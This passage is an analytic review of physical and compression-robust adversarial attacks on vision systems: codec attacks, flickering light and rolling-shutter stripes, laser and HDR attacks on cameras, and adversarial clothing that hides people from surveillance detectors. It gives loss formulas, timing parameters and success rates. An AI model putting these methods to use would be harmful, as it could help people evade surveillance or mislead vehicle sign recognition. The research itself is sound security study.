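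Chang and colleagues also tested the universal patterns on codecs they hadn't used in training. The neural ones were variants of the three training codecs with somewhat different layers, so the average loss of 2.41 dB is only mild evidence of transfer. The tests with H.264 and H.265 are more informative. The quality attack caused a loss of 3.19 dB with H.264 and 3.47 dB with H.265, compared with 1.31 and 1.71 dB for random noise. The bandwidth attack raised H.265's bit rate by 78.4%, but random noise raised it by 62.1%.

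These tests with standard codecs measured only quality and bit rate. Every test of the classifier attack used DVC, so the claim that the attack withstands compression rests on one neural codec that the attacker had trained against.

### Why did U3D survive H.264?

Chang and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks on video classifiers lose their effect under compression, and cite U3D, the procedural noise by Xie and colleagues, as an example. But Xie and colleagues fooled a classifier in 44 of 50 trials on a stream they re-encoded with H.264.

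The detailed results reduce the conflict. The table shows the share of Jester videos that each classifier mislabelled after DVC compression. The universal RoVISQ pattern uses the bandwidth objective, with I3D as the surrogate classifier.

| Perturbation and target | λ = 256 (lowest bit rate) | 512 | 1024 | 2048 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3D, TPN | 7.4% | 17.5% | 19.4% | 36.1% |
| U3D, SlowFast | 10.2% | 24.1% | 37.0% | 60.2% |
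| RoVISQ, TPN | 71.3% | 76.9% | 79.6% | 82.4% |
| RoVISQ, SlowFast | 73.2% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

At the lowest bit rate, U3D does almost nothing, since these classifiers mislabel about one clean gesture video in ten anyway. At the highest, it fools SlowFast on most videos. Compression weakens U3D a great deal but doesn't always remove it. (For I3D at the highest bit rate, the paper gives U3D's success as 48.1% in one place and 36.1% in another, for what seems to be the same test.)

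Bit rate alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the H.264 result. Xie and colleagues streamed at about 350 kilobits a second, or roughly 0.18 bits per pixel for UCF101 videos at their original size of 320 by 240 pixels. DVC averaged 0.16 to 0.28 bits per pixel on the standard test videos, so the H.264 bit rate wasn't unusually high. *CFE-PPAR* (2026), a paper on action recognition, treats 0.40 bits per pixel as low.

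The position of the noise in the pipeline doesn't explain it either. In both experiments, the attacker added the noise to decoded frames, which were then encoded once more.

U3D's smooth, low-frequency texture should survive better than a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel, as in the 8 by 8 example. But both groups tested U3D, so this explains their conflicting results only if their textures differed. The textures may have differed, because the search for good settings doesn't account for compression and could select textures too fine to survive it. On still images, *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that finer Perlin noise tended to fool classifiers on more images, while finer Gabor noise tended to fool them on fewer.

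That leaves the codec, the classifier and the footage. A neural codec might be better at removing unfamiliar textures, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compared codecs on attacked still photographs of faces. JPEG 2000, a conventional codec, removed the most perturbation in almost every case, and one of the paper's own neural codecs removed the least overall. Tighter size limits made conventional codecs remove more but hardly changed how much the neural ones removed. By contrast, DVC's effect on U3D depended strongly on the bit rate.

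The classifier also matters. In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) passed U3D videos from UCF101 through ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs single frames. Afterwards, C3D labelled 70.9% of the videos correctly, but I3D labelled only 18.3% correctly. A codec may also affect perturbations in Jester and UCF101 videos differently, because Jester gestures depend more on motion than UCF101 actions do.

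Some of the 44 successes may also be ordinary mistakes, since lossy compression lowers the accuracy of action recognition even without an attack. Xie and colleagues don't report an error rate for clean video compressed the same way. The test used only five videos, with ten perturbations each. Sending the same noise through H.264 and DVC, at equal quality and with the same classifier, would show how much the codec matters. Apparently nobody has published that comparison.

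### Flicker that disrupts a neural codec

A shift in the colour of a whole frame is stored almost entirely in each block's average colour, so coarse rounding does not easily remove it. The shift also makes neighbouring frames less alike, which makes the codec's predictions less accurate. *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) combines the flicker of Pony and colleagues with the RoVISQ objectives. A pattern for a ten-frame group has only 30 adjustable values. The loss rewards distortion, extra bits and wrong labels, and keeps Pony and colleagues' penalties on the flicker.

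In digital tests with DVC on Jester, the per-video flicker raised the bit rate by up to 2.23 times. The paper gives an average of 2.34 times for the universal flicker on unfamiliar codecs. This is puzzling, because the universal flicker is the weaker attack and its average shouldn't exceed the per-video flicker's maximum. The universal flicker lowered quality by 13.01 dB on average, but random flicker also lowered it by 10.47 dB. A uniform shift at the study's limit of 0.2 (presumably a fifth of the pixel range) leaves a quality of only 14 dB before any compression, so the codec can't have caused most of this loss.

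The results for classifiers are clearer. After DVC compression, a universal flicker made using one classifier fooled another on 83.3% to 86.1% of the videos, compared with 96.3% to 98.1% for per-video flicker. Both ranges are far above the normal error rate of about 10%.

Chang and colleagues then produced the flicker with a smart bulb in a room. Quality fell by up to 6.5 dB, and the bit rate rose by up to 1.6 times. Random flicker had also raised the bit rate by 1.6 times on average in the digital test, so the optimised pattern may not have caused the increase. They report no classifier test with the bulb and no test with H.264 or H.265. Those codecs have an optional tool, weighted prediction, that corrects for uniform changes in brightness between frames and could reduce the effect.

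### Resizing, repeated compression and changing bit rates

Most systems shrink frames before classifying them. If each new pixel is the average of a 2 by 2 block, a fine checkerboard of +10 and −10 disappears while a smooth shift of +10 remains. The effect of resizing on a real attack depends on how the attack was made. In the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, cropping and resizing reduced the success rate of a standard iterative attack only from 93.0% to 87.5%, but cut the rate for an attack by Korhonen and colleagues from 87.5% to 24.5%. The benchmark's defences include JPEG, a still-image format, but no video codec.

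Attackers can also include resizing in the optimisation. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) uses perturbations to stop video-language models from describing videos. Once training included resizing, its attack still worked on videos shrunk from 224 to 112 pixels a side. The paper also reports that the perturbations survive conversion with the FFV1 codec, but FFV1 is lossless, so that result doesn't show whether they would survive the lossy compression used in ordinary streaming.

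Several studies use JPEG as a stand-in for video compression. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) uses it to imitate an upload to a video site. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so it can't reproduce the effects of a codec predicting one frame from another. It can still show how much an extra processing step weakens a perturbation. When Chang and colleagues applied JPEG before DVC in the *RoVISQ* experiments, the universal pattern's success on UCF101 fell from about 81% to between 61.2% and 72.2%, depending on the classifier.

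Live services often use adaptive bit rate, which lowers the resolution or quality when the network slows down. If U3D behaves as it did with DVC, its success rate against SlowFast could vary between 10% and 60% within one stream. A bandwidth attack might weaken itself by triggering a switch to stronger compression. There seem to be no published tests of universal video perturbations under adaptive bit rate or with AV1, a newer standard codec.

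Defenders can also use compression on purpose. Song and colleagues trained a network that turns each frame into a sparse code, replaces the values in the code with the nearest of 1,024 stored ones and rebuilds the frame. It restored the correct label for 83.1% to 94.4% of videos perturbed with U3D and lowered accuracy on clean videos by only two to five percentage points. U3D was not designed to overcome this defence, and an attack that is may do better. In tests on still images, *Keep It Real* (2025) found that attacks designed around a compression defence broke most such defences, and only codecs that fill in realistic detail resisted them.

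Compression can even help an attacker who plans for it. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) altered the compressed form of still images instead of their pixels. These attacks were substantially more effective than ordinary ones with the same nominal perturbation budget. The researchers attribute this to the loss of information during compression, which moves images closer to the classifier's decision boundaries, so a smaller change pushes them across.

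## Can flickering light fool a video model?

A lamp can produce the flickering attack by Pony and colleagues because the attack adds only a single colour shift to each frame, or 270 numbers for a 90-frame I3D clip. Each frame looks like an ordinary picture with a colour cast, so the attack depends on how the colour changes over time.

### Computing the flicker

The method minimises the average loss over N training videos plus two penalties:

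minimise over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) + λ[β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)]

The weights λ, β₁ and β₂ set how much the penalties count. The loss L depends on g, which equals the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, plus a margin m. L is 0 if g is below 0, g²/m if g is between 0 and m, and g if g is at least m.

If the margin is 0.05 and I3D gives "ironing" a probability of 0.60 and its second choice 0.30, then g and the loss are both 0.35. Once a wrong class leads by 0.05, the loss is zero and only the penalties remain, so the optimiser weakens the flicker as long as the wrong class keeps that lead. In one example, the label changed after about 40 rounds. The flicker soon began to shrink, and by round 600 the lead had settled at 0.05.

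The first penalty limits the size of the colour shift, which Pony and colleagues call its thickness. The second limits how fast the shift changes, or its roughness:

D₁ = average of δₜ²

D₂ = average of (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + average of (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

The averages cover all frames and the three colours. A constant tint of 5 steps and a shift that alternates between +5 and −5 both have a D₁ of 25. But D₂ is 0 for the constant tint and 500 for the alternating shift, which a viewer would see as flicker.

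The thickness penalty favors a weaker flicker, while the roughness penalty favors a smoother one. For a video of a person juggling, Pony and colleagues computed one flicker with only the thickness penalty and another with only the roughness penalty. The first had an average shift of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average change between frames of 4.84%. The second had an average shift of 7.45% but changed by only 2.20% between frames. Pony and colleagues found the stronger, smoother flicker harder to notice, although they report no viewer study.

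These are the digital results for I3D:

| Flicker | Fooling ratio | Average shift | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| Separate for each action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Universal | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Universal and shift-invariant | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the extra strength is needed to make one flicker work on different videos of the same action. Making it work on all 400 actions takes only a little more. The shift-invariant flicker, trained with the cyclic shifts described earlier, changes each colour by an average of 46 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

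### How much does any strong flicker do?

A colour shift this large might confuse a classifier even without optimisation. To check, Pony and colleagues compared the universal flicker with three random ones. The first takes random values between the lowest and highest values of the optimised pattern, the second uses only those two extremes, and the third shuffles the optimised pattern across frames and colours. They tested I3D and three 16-frame classifiers called R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3. With a limit of 20% of the pixel range, or 51 steps, the fooling ratios were:

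| Flicker | I3D | R(2+1)D | R3D | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 32.1% | 22.2% | 37.1% | 30.0% |
| Random, extremes only | 48.0% | 42.0% | 54.6% | 44.0% |
| Optimised, then shuffled | 42.0% | 39.0% | 57.6% | 47.1% |
| Optimised for another 16-frame model | Not tested | 55.8–58.5% | 70.4–74.6% | 59.2–60.7% |
| Optimised for this model | 93.0% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 77.1% |

Random flicker fools I3D on 32% to 48% of the videos, which is between a third and a half of what the optimised flicker achieves. The rest of the optimised flicker's effect depends on the order of its values. Shuffling them reduces the fooling ratio from 93.0% to 42.0%.

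The optimised flicker also needs to be strong. At a limit of 5%, or about 13 steps, it fooled I3D on only 26.2% of the videos, though that was still more than the 8.4% to 12.2% for the random versions.

An attacker without access to the model loses much of the advantage. When a flicker made for one of the 16-frame models was used on another, it beat the best random flicker by only 12 to 17 percentage points. Those three models are also similar, since all use the same 18-layer design. Pony and colleagues didn't test transfer to or from I3D, because it takes clips of a different length.

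### The test with a smart bulb

For the physical test, Pony and colleagues filmed a person performing actions in a room lit by a coloured smart bulb. The camera recorded 25 frames a second, and I3D classified the latest 90 frames twice a second. A bulb can't produce negative light, so they set it to about half its maximum brightness and varied it up and down from there. They also calibrated the colours, and they smoothed the pattern because the bulb takes time to change.

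At 25 frames a second, the 90-frame buffer holds 3.6 seconds of video. One second after the bulb starts to flicker, 25 of those frames carry the flicker, and after 3.6 seconds all of them do. The label can change earlier, but the attack reaches full strength only then. The flicker also stays in the buffer for up to 3.6 seconds after the bulb stops flickering.

In one version of the test, Pony and colleagues recorded the scene beforehand and computed a flicker for that recording. They then played the flicker in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. In one example, the probability of "ironing" collapsed during the attack and "drawing" became the most likely label. The other version used the universal, shift-invariant flicker and needed no knowledge of the scene. They say that people can see this pattern.

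The paper supports both versions with videos but reports no physical fooling ratio and no test with random flicker from the bulb. The videos show that a bulb can change I3D's prediction, but not how much the optimisation contributes, because the digital comparison suggests that random flicker could also fool the model fairly often. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* attributes a 93% fooling ratio to the bulb, but that figure comes from the digital test.

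The success rate in a room could well be lower, because the digital attack shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, while a lamp changes some parts of the picture more than others. Lamplight reaches the camera after reflecting off surfaces, so a white wall changes far more than a black coat, and a bright window barely changes at all. Daylight also reduces the bulb's share of the total light.

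As of 2023, the survey had found no other physical attack on action recognition. Since the flicker attack was introduced, researchers have used it mainly in digital form. For instance, *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) describes it as an offset to the pixel values. Apparently nobody has published an independent replication of the room test with a measured success rate.

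### Light that changes too fast to see

At 25 frames a second, a flicker with one colour per frame can complete at most 12.5 cycles a second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, put the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 cycles a second, so viewers can miss this flicker only if it is weak or smooth. A light that flickers faster than the limit looks steady to people but can still leave a pattern in the video.

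The pattern comes from the rolling shutter, the way most cheap sensors record a frame row by row. If a lamp switches on and off during the scan, some rows record it on and others record it off, which produces horizontal bands. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives their height as

w = (n/T) × 1/(2f)

where n is the number of rows and f is the number of on-off cycles a second. The paper calls T the exposure time, but the formula works when T is the time the sensor takes to scan all the rows.

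Suppose a sensor reads 1,080 rows in 30 milliseconds, or 36 rows per millisecond. A lamp switching at 500 hertz is on for one millisecond and off for the next, so each band is 36 rows high. The frame contains 15 bright bands and 15 dark ones.

The sharpness of the bands depends on the exposure time, which is how long each row collects light. With an exposure of half a millisecond, the edge between two bands blurs over 18 rows. At two milliseconds, every row collects light for one full cycle of the lamp, so all rows receive the same amount and the bands disappear.

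Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, turned this effect into an attack on an image classifier. They model the picture as

I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_lamp(x, y)·g(y)

I_amb is the picture under room light, and I_lamp is what the attacker's lamp would add at full brightness. g(y) is the lamp's average brightness while row y collects light. Because g depends only on the row, the attacker can make coloured horizontal stripes but no other shapes.

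The lamp isn't synchronized with the camera's frames, so the stripes can appear at any height. This is the same boundary effect, but with rows instead of frames. Sayles and colleagues address it in a similar way, by averaging the loss over cyclic shifts of the light signal, as well as over camera angles and errors in colour.

They tested the attack on ResNet-101 with a phone camera and two LEDs, using a light signal computed for a particular coffee mug. The classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of pictures taken from different positions with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. At 1/750 of a second, with a signal made for that exposure, it did so in 72%. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second and weakened as the room light became stronger relative to the LEDs.

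Stripes can't produce every wrong label. Sayles and colleagues first searched for wrong labels that were easy to induce for each object, and even among those, success rates varied widely. In simulation, the classifier labeled a mug "perfume" 99% of the time, but a rifle "binoculars" only 35% of the time.

Each signal was also made for a known object, so these aren't universal perturbations in the sense used for video. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) comes closer, with light patterns designed to work on different faces.

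### A laser aimed at the camera

The attack by Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, needs no knowledge of the scene. A pulsed laser pointed at the camera puts bright stripes across the image. The stripes appeared on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tested, including home and surveillance cameras, but not on the one global-shutter camera, which exposes all its rows at once.

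The height of a stripe in rows is roughly the sum of the exposure time and the length of the laser pulse, divided by the delay between rows. One of the surveillance cameras had a delay of 18.5 microseconds, so a 200-microsecond exposure and a 50-microsecond pulse would make a stripe about 14 rows tall. In dim light, the camera lengthens its exposure, which makes the stripes too tall for a fine pattern.

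To measure the effect on object detection, Köhler and colleagues recorded stripes from this camera and overlaid them on driving and surveillance videos. At 750 pulses a second, each frame contained about 15 stripes. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the striped frame overlapped its original box enough.

According to the paper's summary, the attack hid up to 75% of objects, but some detailed results are higher. With the longest exposure and pulses, it hid up to 90% of objects from SSD, a fast detector, and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN, which is slower but more accurate. The stripes came from a real camera, but the combined frames were simulated and don't fully reproduce how a camera would adjust its exposure or focus during an attack.

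The attacker in this study can't see the video, so the stripes appear at random heights and the pattern isn't optimised for a particular object. The laser can strongly distort much of the picture, which may be why the attack still works.

### Keeping the stripes on a moving target

A wrong answer in one frame may not matter if the next frame is classified correctly. Guo and colleagues built GhostStripe to produce the same wrong answer over many frames. An LED lights a traffic sign as a car drives towards it, and the car's camera records coloured stripes on the sign.

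The camera in the GhostStripe study takes 30 microseconds per row. If the light's cycle is 0.3 milliseconds shorter than the time between frames, the stripes move by 10 rows per frame, or 300 rows a second at 30 frames a second. GhostStripe therefore matches the light's cycle to the frame rate. The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches, so GhostStripe tracks the car and adjusts the timing of the light. The attacker has to know the camera's specifications and have at least query access to the sign classifier.

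In the first version, the stripes stay in place but their height in the picture is unknown, so the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives. The second version lets the attacker choose, but it assumes that they have physical access to the car and have attached a sensor that detects when each frame begins. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes a similar limitation in an earlier laser attack that swapped red and green traffic lights. That attack had to track the car and synchronise with its camera.

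Guo and colleagues drove a car past a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour on partly cloudy days. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, the first version of the attack caused errors in 81.5% of frames on average. The second made the classifier report "priority road" in 83.2% of frames. The paper's headline figures of 94% and 97% come from the best runs.

Random stripes had almost no effect. The method by Sayles and colleagues, which doesn't hold the stripes still, caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4%. Timing therefore matters a great deal for an attacker who needs a consistent wrong label.

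The attack's success depended on the sign and the exposure. In a stationary test, the first version misled the classifier about a yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had full access to the model, and in 0% when the attacker could only query it. At an exposure of 1/250 of a second, the second version never produced the intended label. For a sign 150 rows high in the picture, that exposure blurs each change of light over about 133 rows, which leaves almost no room for separate stripes. Guo and colleagues argue that vehicle cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. A fixed indoor camera has less need for short exposures.

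Bright surroundings help these attacks by making the camera shorten its exposure, which sharpens the stripes, but they also drown out the attacker's lamp. Guo and colleagues used 30 LED units outdoors and say direct sunlight on the sign would be a problem.

In a follow-up, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the recorded signs on a second classifier that the attack hadn't been optimised for. The targeted version, which aims for a chosen label, lost much more of its effect than the untargeted version. When they optimised the attack for the second classifier, it could fool that classifier too.

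All these classifiers and detectors process single frames. There seems to be no published test of rolling-shutter stripes against an action classifier such as I3D, so the results don't show whether combining many frames would weaken or strengthen the attack.

### Pulses that upset the camera's own processing

Many newer cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR), which combines several exposures of different lengths into each frame so that both the bright and dark parts of a scene remain visible. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a light pulsing 120 times a second at such cameras. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the exposures no longer match when the camera merges them. On some cameras, the merged frame came out nearly black.

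In a dim room, with the attack's flickering light two metres from the camera, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of equal strength, and 24.9% were at least 80% darker than under light flashing at random frequencies. For a Wyze security camera, the figures were 33.7% and 33.5%. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials with the attack, but in none of the twenty trials with the steady or randomly flashing light.

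Other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in small areas. In a camera running without HDR, 27.0% of frames were also at least 50% darker than under steady light, so merging exposures can't explain every failure. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and was slight in daylight.

The attack needs no access to the recognition model, because it damages the picture before the model receives it. But it gives the attacker little control over the model's output. In a test with a parked car, the driver-assistance system OpenPilot stopped displaying a planned path. The experiment couldn't show which part of the system had failed.

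### Who would notice?

In these papers, "invisible" means that people at the scene see a steady lamp. The stripes appear in the recorded video, where an operator watching the monitor could see them. That matters more for a staffed security system than for a car, where nobody normally watches the camera's output. People at the scene might also wonder why there is a lamp next to a road sign. Guo and colleagues leave studying this to future work.

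The slow universal flicker is visible in the room and on the monitor. Pony and colleagues suggest that it suits systems that nobody is watching, or places where an observer would mistake it for a faulty light.

Software may detect attacks that people miss, but a simple check for sudden changes between frames isn't enough. In one comparison, Köhler and colleagues found that a threshold that raised no false alarms caught every attack that blinded the camera with steady light but only 6.55% of the striped frames. When they added a small detection stage to the object detector's network, it correctly classified 98.8% to 99.6% of test frames as striped or clean. They trained and tested it on the same kind of overlaid stripes, so stripes from a different camera or in a different pattern might be harder to detect.

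A system can also look for labels that keep changing. GhostStripe was designed to avoid this. In the 2025 study, its targeted version escaped such a check in 73.3% of runs when the check's false-alarm rate was below 0.2%, and in about 30% of runs when the rate was 5.3%.

Guo and colleagues had more success with a detector that looks for the coloured edges of the stripes. It caught 95.9% of the attacked signs in their road footage and falsely flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. Checking every frame at 30 frames a second would produce roughly one false alarm every two seconds while a clean sign was in view, so the system would probably need to combine results from several frames before raising an alarm.

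A global shutter prevents the stripes but costs more. It wouldn't stop the slow flicker, which changes the colour of the whole frame regardless of the order in which the sensor reads its rows.

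## Do printed patches work while people and cameras move?

A printed patch avoids the timing problems of flickering light because its print never changes, and in that sense it is universal over time by design. It also has no perturbation budget, because it can use any colour a printer can produce. But on camera, the pattern shrinks, turns, creases and passes through shadow as the wearer walks.

Most research on printed patches tries to hide people from detectors. Far fewer studies have tried to fool action classifiers this way.

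### Training a patch on pictures of pedestrians

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced a patch that many later studies use for comparison. The patch targets YOLOv2, a fast detector that gives each candidate box an objectness score, an estimate of the probability that the box contains an object. If every box around a person scores below a threshold, the detector doesn't report the person.

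In each round of training, YOLOv2 first finds the people in a set of photographs. The program pastes the current patch onto each person after rotating it by up to 20 degrees and randomly changing its size, brightness and contrast. It also adds noise. This is the averaging over transformations described earlier. The program then runs the detector again and adjusts the patch to lower

L = L_obj + αL_nps + βL_tv

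L_obj is the highest objectness score left in the picture. L_nps adds up the distance from each pixel to the nearest printable colour, and L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine noise that a camera would blur. The weights α and β balance the three parts.

In the digital test, YOLOv2 found 26.46% of people with the patch and 87.14% of people with a patch of random noise. It found 100% of people without a patch, but only because Thys and colleagues used its own detections as the correct answers. A patch made to lower the "person" score instead of the objectness score worked much less well, leaving 77.58% of people detected. One patch made to lower the product of the two scores looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

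Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They found it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate for these physical tests.

### A pattern that bends with the cloth

A T-shirt creases in ways that cardboard doesn't. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these creases by filming people in a shirt with a checkerboard print and matching the corners of the squares between frames. From the matched corners, they calculated how far every other point on the cloth had moved:

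Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a point with coordinates φ and ψ, the p̂ᵢ are the checkerboard corners, and Δ is the movement in one direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly, and the sum adds local bends around the corners. During training, the program applies these distortions along with the usual random changes. It also replaces each colour with the one a printed shirt would show, using a formula that Xu and colleagues fitted to 960 pairs of digital and printed colours.

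They then filmed people walking in the finished shirts. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without creases in training | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with creases in training | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

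Modelling the creases raised the attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points in the physical tests, but the detector still found the wearer in a large share of frames. The shirt worked well at angles up to about 20 degrees from head-on and distances up to about four metres. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond seven metres the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly. The attack worked in 63% of frames when the wearer was running in place, but in only 32% when the wearer was sitting.

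In the digital test, a shirt pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Training the pattern on both detectors at once raised success to 53% for YOLOv2 and 47% for Faster R-CNN.

### Whole garments and a surveillance camera

A patch on the chest is hidden from the camera when the wearer turns around. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore covered entire shirts, skirts and dresses with a pattern. The camouflage clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) had a success rate above 90% in physical tests at most angles around the wearer.

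The most relevant test for security cameras comes from Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*. They used a 1,920 by 1,080 Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted three metres high indoors and five metres high outdoors. Their training includes simulated walking sequences, with a loss that depends on how long the person has already gone undetected. For each frame t, they calculate a score Sₜ that is close to 1 if the detector misses the person and close to 0 if it doesn't. The loss is

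1 − (Σ wₜSₜ)/(Σ wₜ), with wₜ = α^(T−t) · (1 + λ Σᵢ Sᵢ·Sᵢ₊₁·…·Sₜ₋₁)

T is the number of frames, and i runs from 1 to t − 1. If α and λ are both 1 and the detector has missed the person three times in a row, the fourth frame has a weight of 4. If it found the person in the third frame, the weight drops back to 1. The loss therefore penalizes a detection that ends a long run of misses more than an isolated one. In an ablation test, adding only this loss raised success from 82.75% to 85.41%, so most of the attack's strength comes from elsewhere.

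In ten videos from the real camera, the detector YOLOv5n found people in the following shares of frames:

| Clothing | Standing | Running | Swinging arms | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | 8.42% | 48.93% | 61.34% | 53.28% |
| Huang and colleagues | 8.73% | 15.82% | 29.27% | 35.63% |

The two patterns work equally well on someone standing still, but the newer one works much better on someone moving. It still works least well on people who are walking, which is what most people on a surveillance camera do. At three metres, the patterns made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 also almost stopped working from a few angles behind the wearer. In simulation, success was close to 100% for cameras up to 60 degrees above horizontal but fell to about 57% for cameras almost directly overhead.

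The physical results cover only older detectors. Huang and colleagues tested newer ones digitally, with a pattern made for YOLOv2. YOLOv8n still detected 63.81% of people, and YOLOv10n detected 67.05%. YOLOv12n, from 2025, detected 92.38%, so the pattern had little effect on it. All three are the smallest versions of their models, and an attacker with full access to a newer detector could probably do better.

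The paper's figures for Faster R-CNN conflict. One table gives success rates of 76.62% to 79.24% at ordinary detection settings for a pattern supposedly made for YOLOv2. Elsewhere, patterns made for YOLO models fool Faster R-CNN only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time. The higher rates may come from a pattern made for Faster R-CNN.

Some defences look for the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reported that two of these, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively removed a printed patch in physical tests. But NAPGuard flagged Huang and colleagues' clothing in only 1 of 525 real images, compared with 378 for an older pattern called T-SEA. Huang and colleagues had smoothed the seams between repeated copies of their pattern, which they believe is why NAPGuard missed it.

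### Distance and resolution

The camera in Huang and colleagues' test captures 1,920 pixels across an 87.6-degree field of view. At ten metres, a patch 40 cm wide spans about 40 pixels. If the system shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across before detection, the patch spans about 9 pixels at ten metres and about 3 at 30 metres, which leaves almost nothing of a detailed pattern.

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by building patches from larger areas of uniform colour. To compare patches fairly, they displayed them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, two to nine metres away. Their patches generally did better than the one by Thys and colleagues, but all the patches tended to become less effective with distance, with large, unexplained jumps. With real people, the patches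 failed in most of the shifted or rotated positions. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors they hadn't trained against, but the results were too poor to report.

Other tests of small patches point the same way:

- In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from zero to nine metres away.
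- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches 24 cm square were most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres.
- In *PapMOT* (2025), which attacks trackers, one patch worked from 0.8 to 3.1 metres, and patches generally had to face within 15 degrees of the camera.

Most ceiling or street cameras film people from farther away than this. But distance doesn't always help the defender, because the detector also has fewer pixels of the person. In Bagley and colleagues' tests, detection scores fell with distance even without an adversarial patch. Huang and colleagues filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away, and their patterned clothing was less effective against Faster R-CNN at close range than at medium or long range. The pattern covers about 85% of the body, so it remains a large part of whatever the camera can see of the person.

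### Darkness and thermal cameras

Poor light makes people harder to detect with or without an attack. In Huang and colleagues' physical test, poor light shortened the range at which the detectors reliably found a person in ordinary clothes by two to five metres, and the adversarial clothing shortened it further.

The simulated night scenes show why a control is necessary. The attack succeeded in 54% to 79% of night images, depending on the pattern, compared with 29% to 46% in sunshine. But the detector already missed 30.56% of people in ordinary clothes at night and only 5.56% in sunshine. With those rates subtracted, the patterned clothing added 24 to 49 percentage points at night and 24 to 40 in sunshine, a much smaller difference than in the raw success rates.

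Thermal cameras record heat and hardly register printed colours. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) therefore uses aerogel, an insulating material, to create a pattern they can detect. Clothing with this pattern had a success rate of 83.17% at first and 77.83% after five hours. In a digital test, a pattern made for YOLOv9 worked against YOLOv11 in 50.28% of cases, and training the pattern on several detectors raised this to 76.01%.

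Some systems combine ordinary and thermal cameras, so hiding from one may not be enough. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes T-shirts designed to hide the wearer from both, and reports physical tests in a lift, a street, a room and a shopping mall.

### Missing a frame and losing a person

These success rates all count frames or images. A surveillance system usually also has a tracker, which links detections over time and gives each person an identity. When the detector misses someone, the tracker predicts their position so that it can resume the track if they are detected again. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, therefore argue that success in single frames is weak evidence of the effect on the whole system.

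Suppose the tracker drops a person after 30 consecutive missed frames, or one second of video. If the detector misses the person in 70% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses a given run of 30 frames is 0.7³⁰, or about 0.002%. If it misses the person in 95% of frames, the chance is about 21%.

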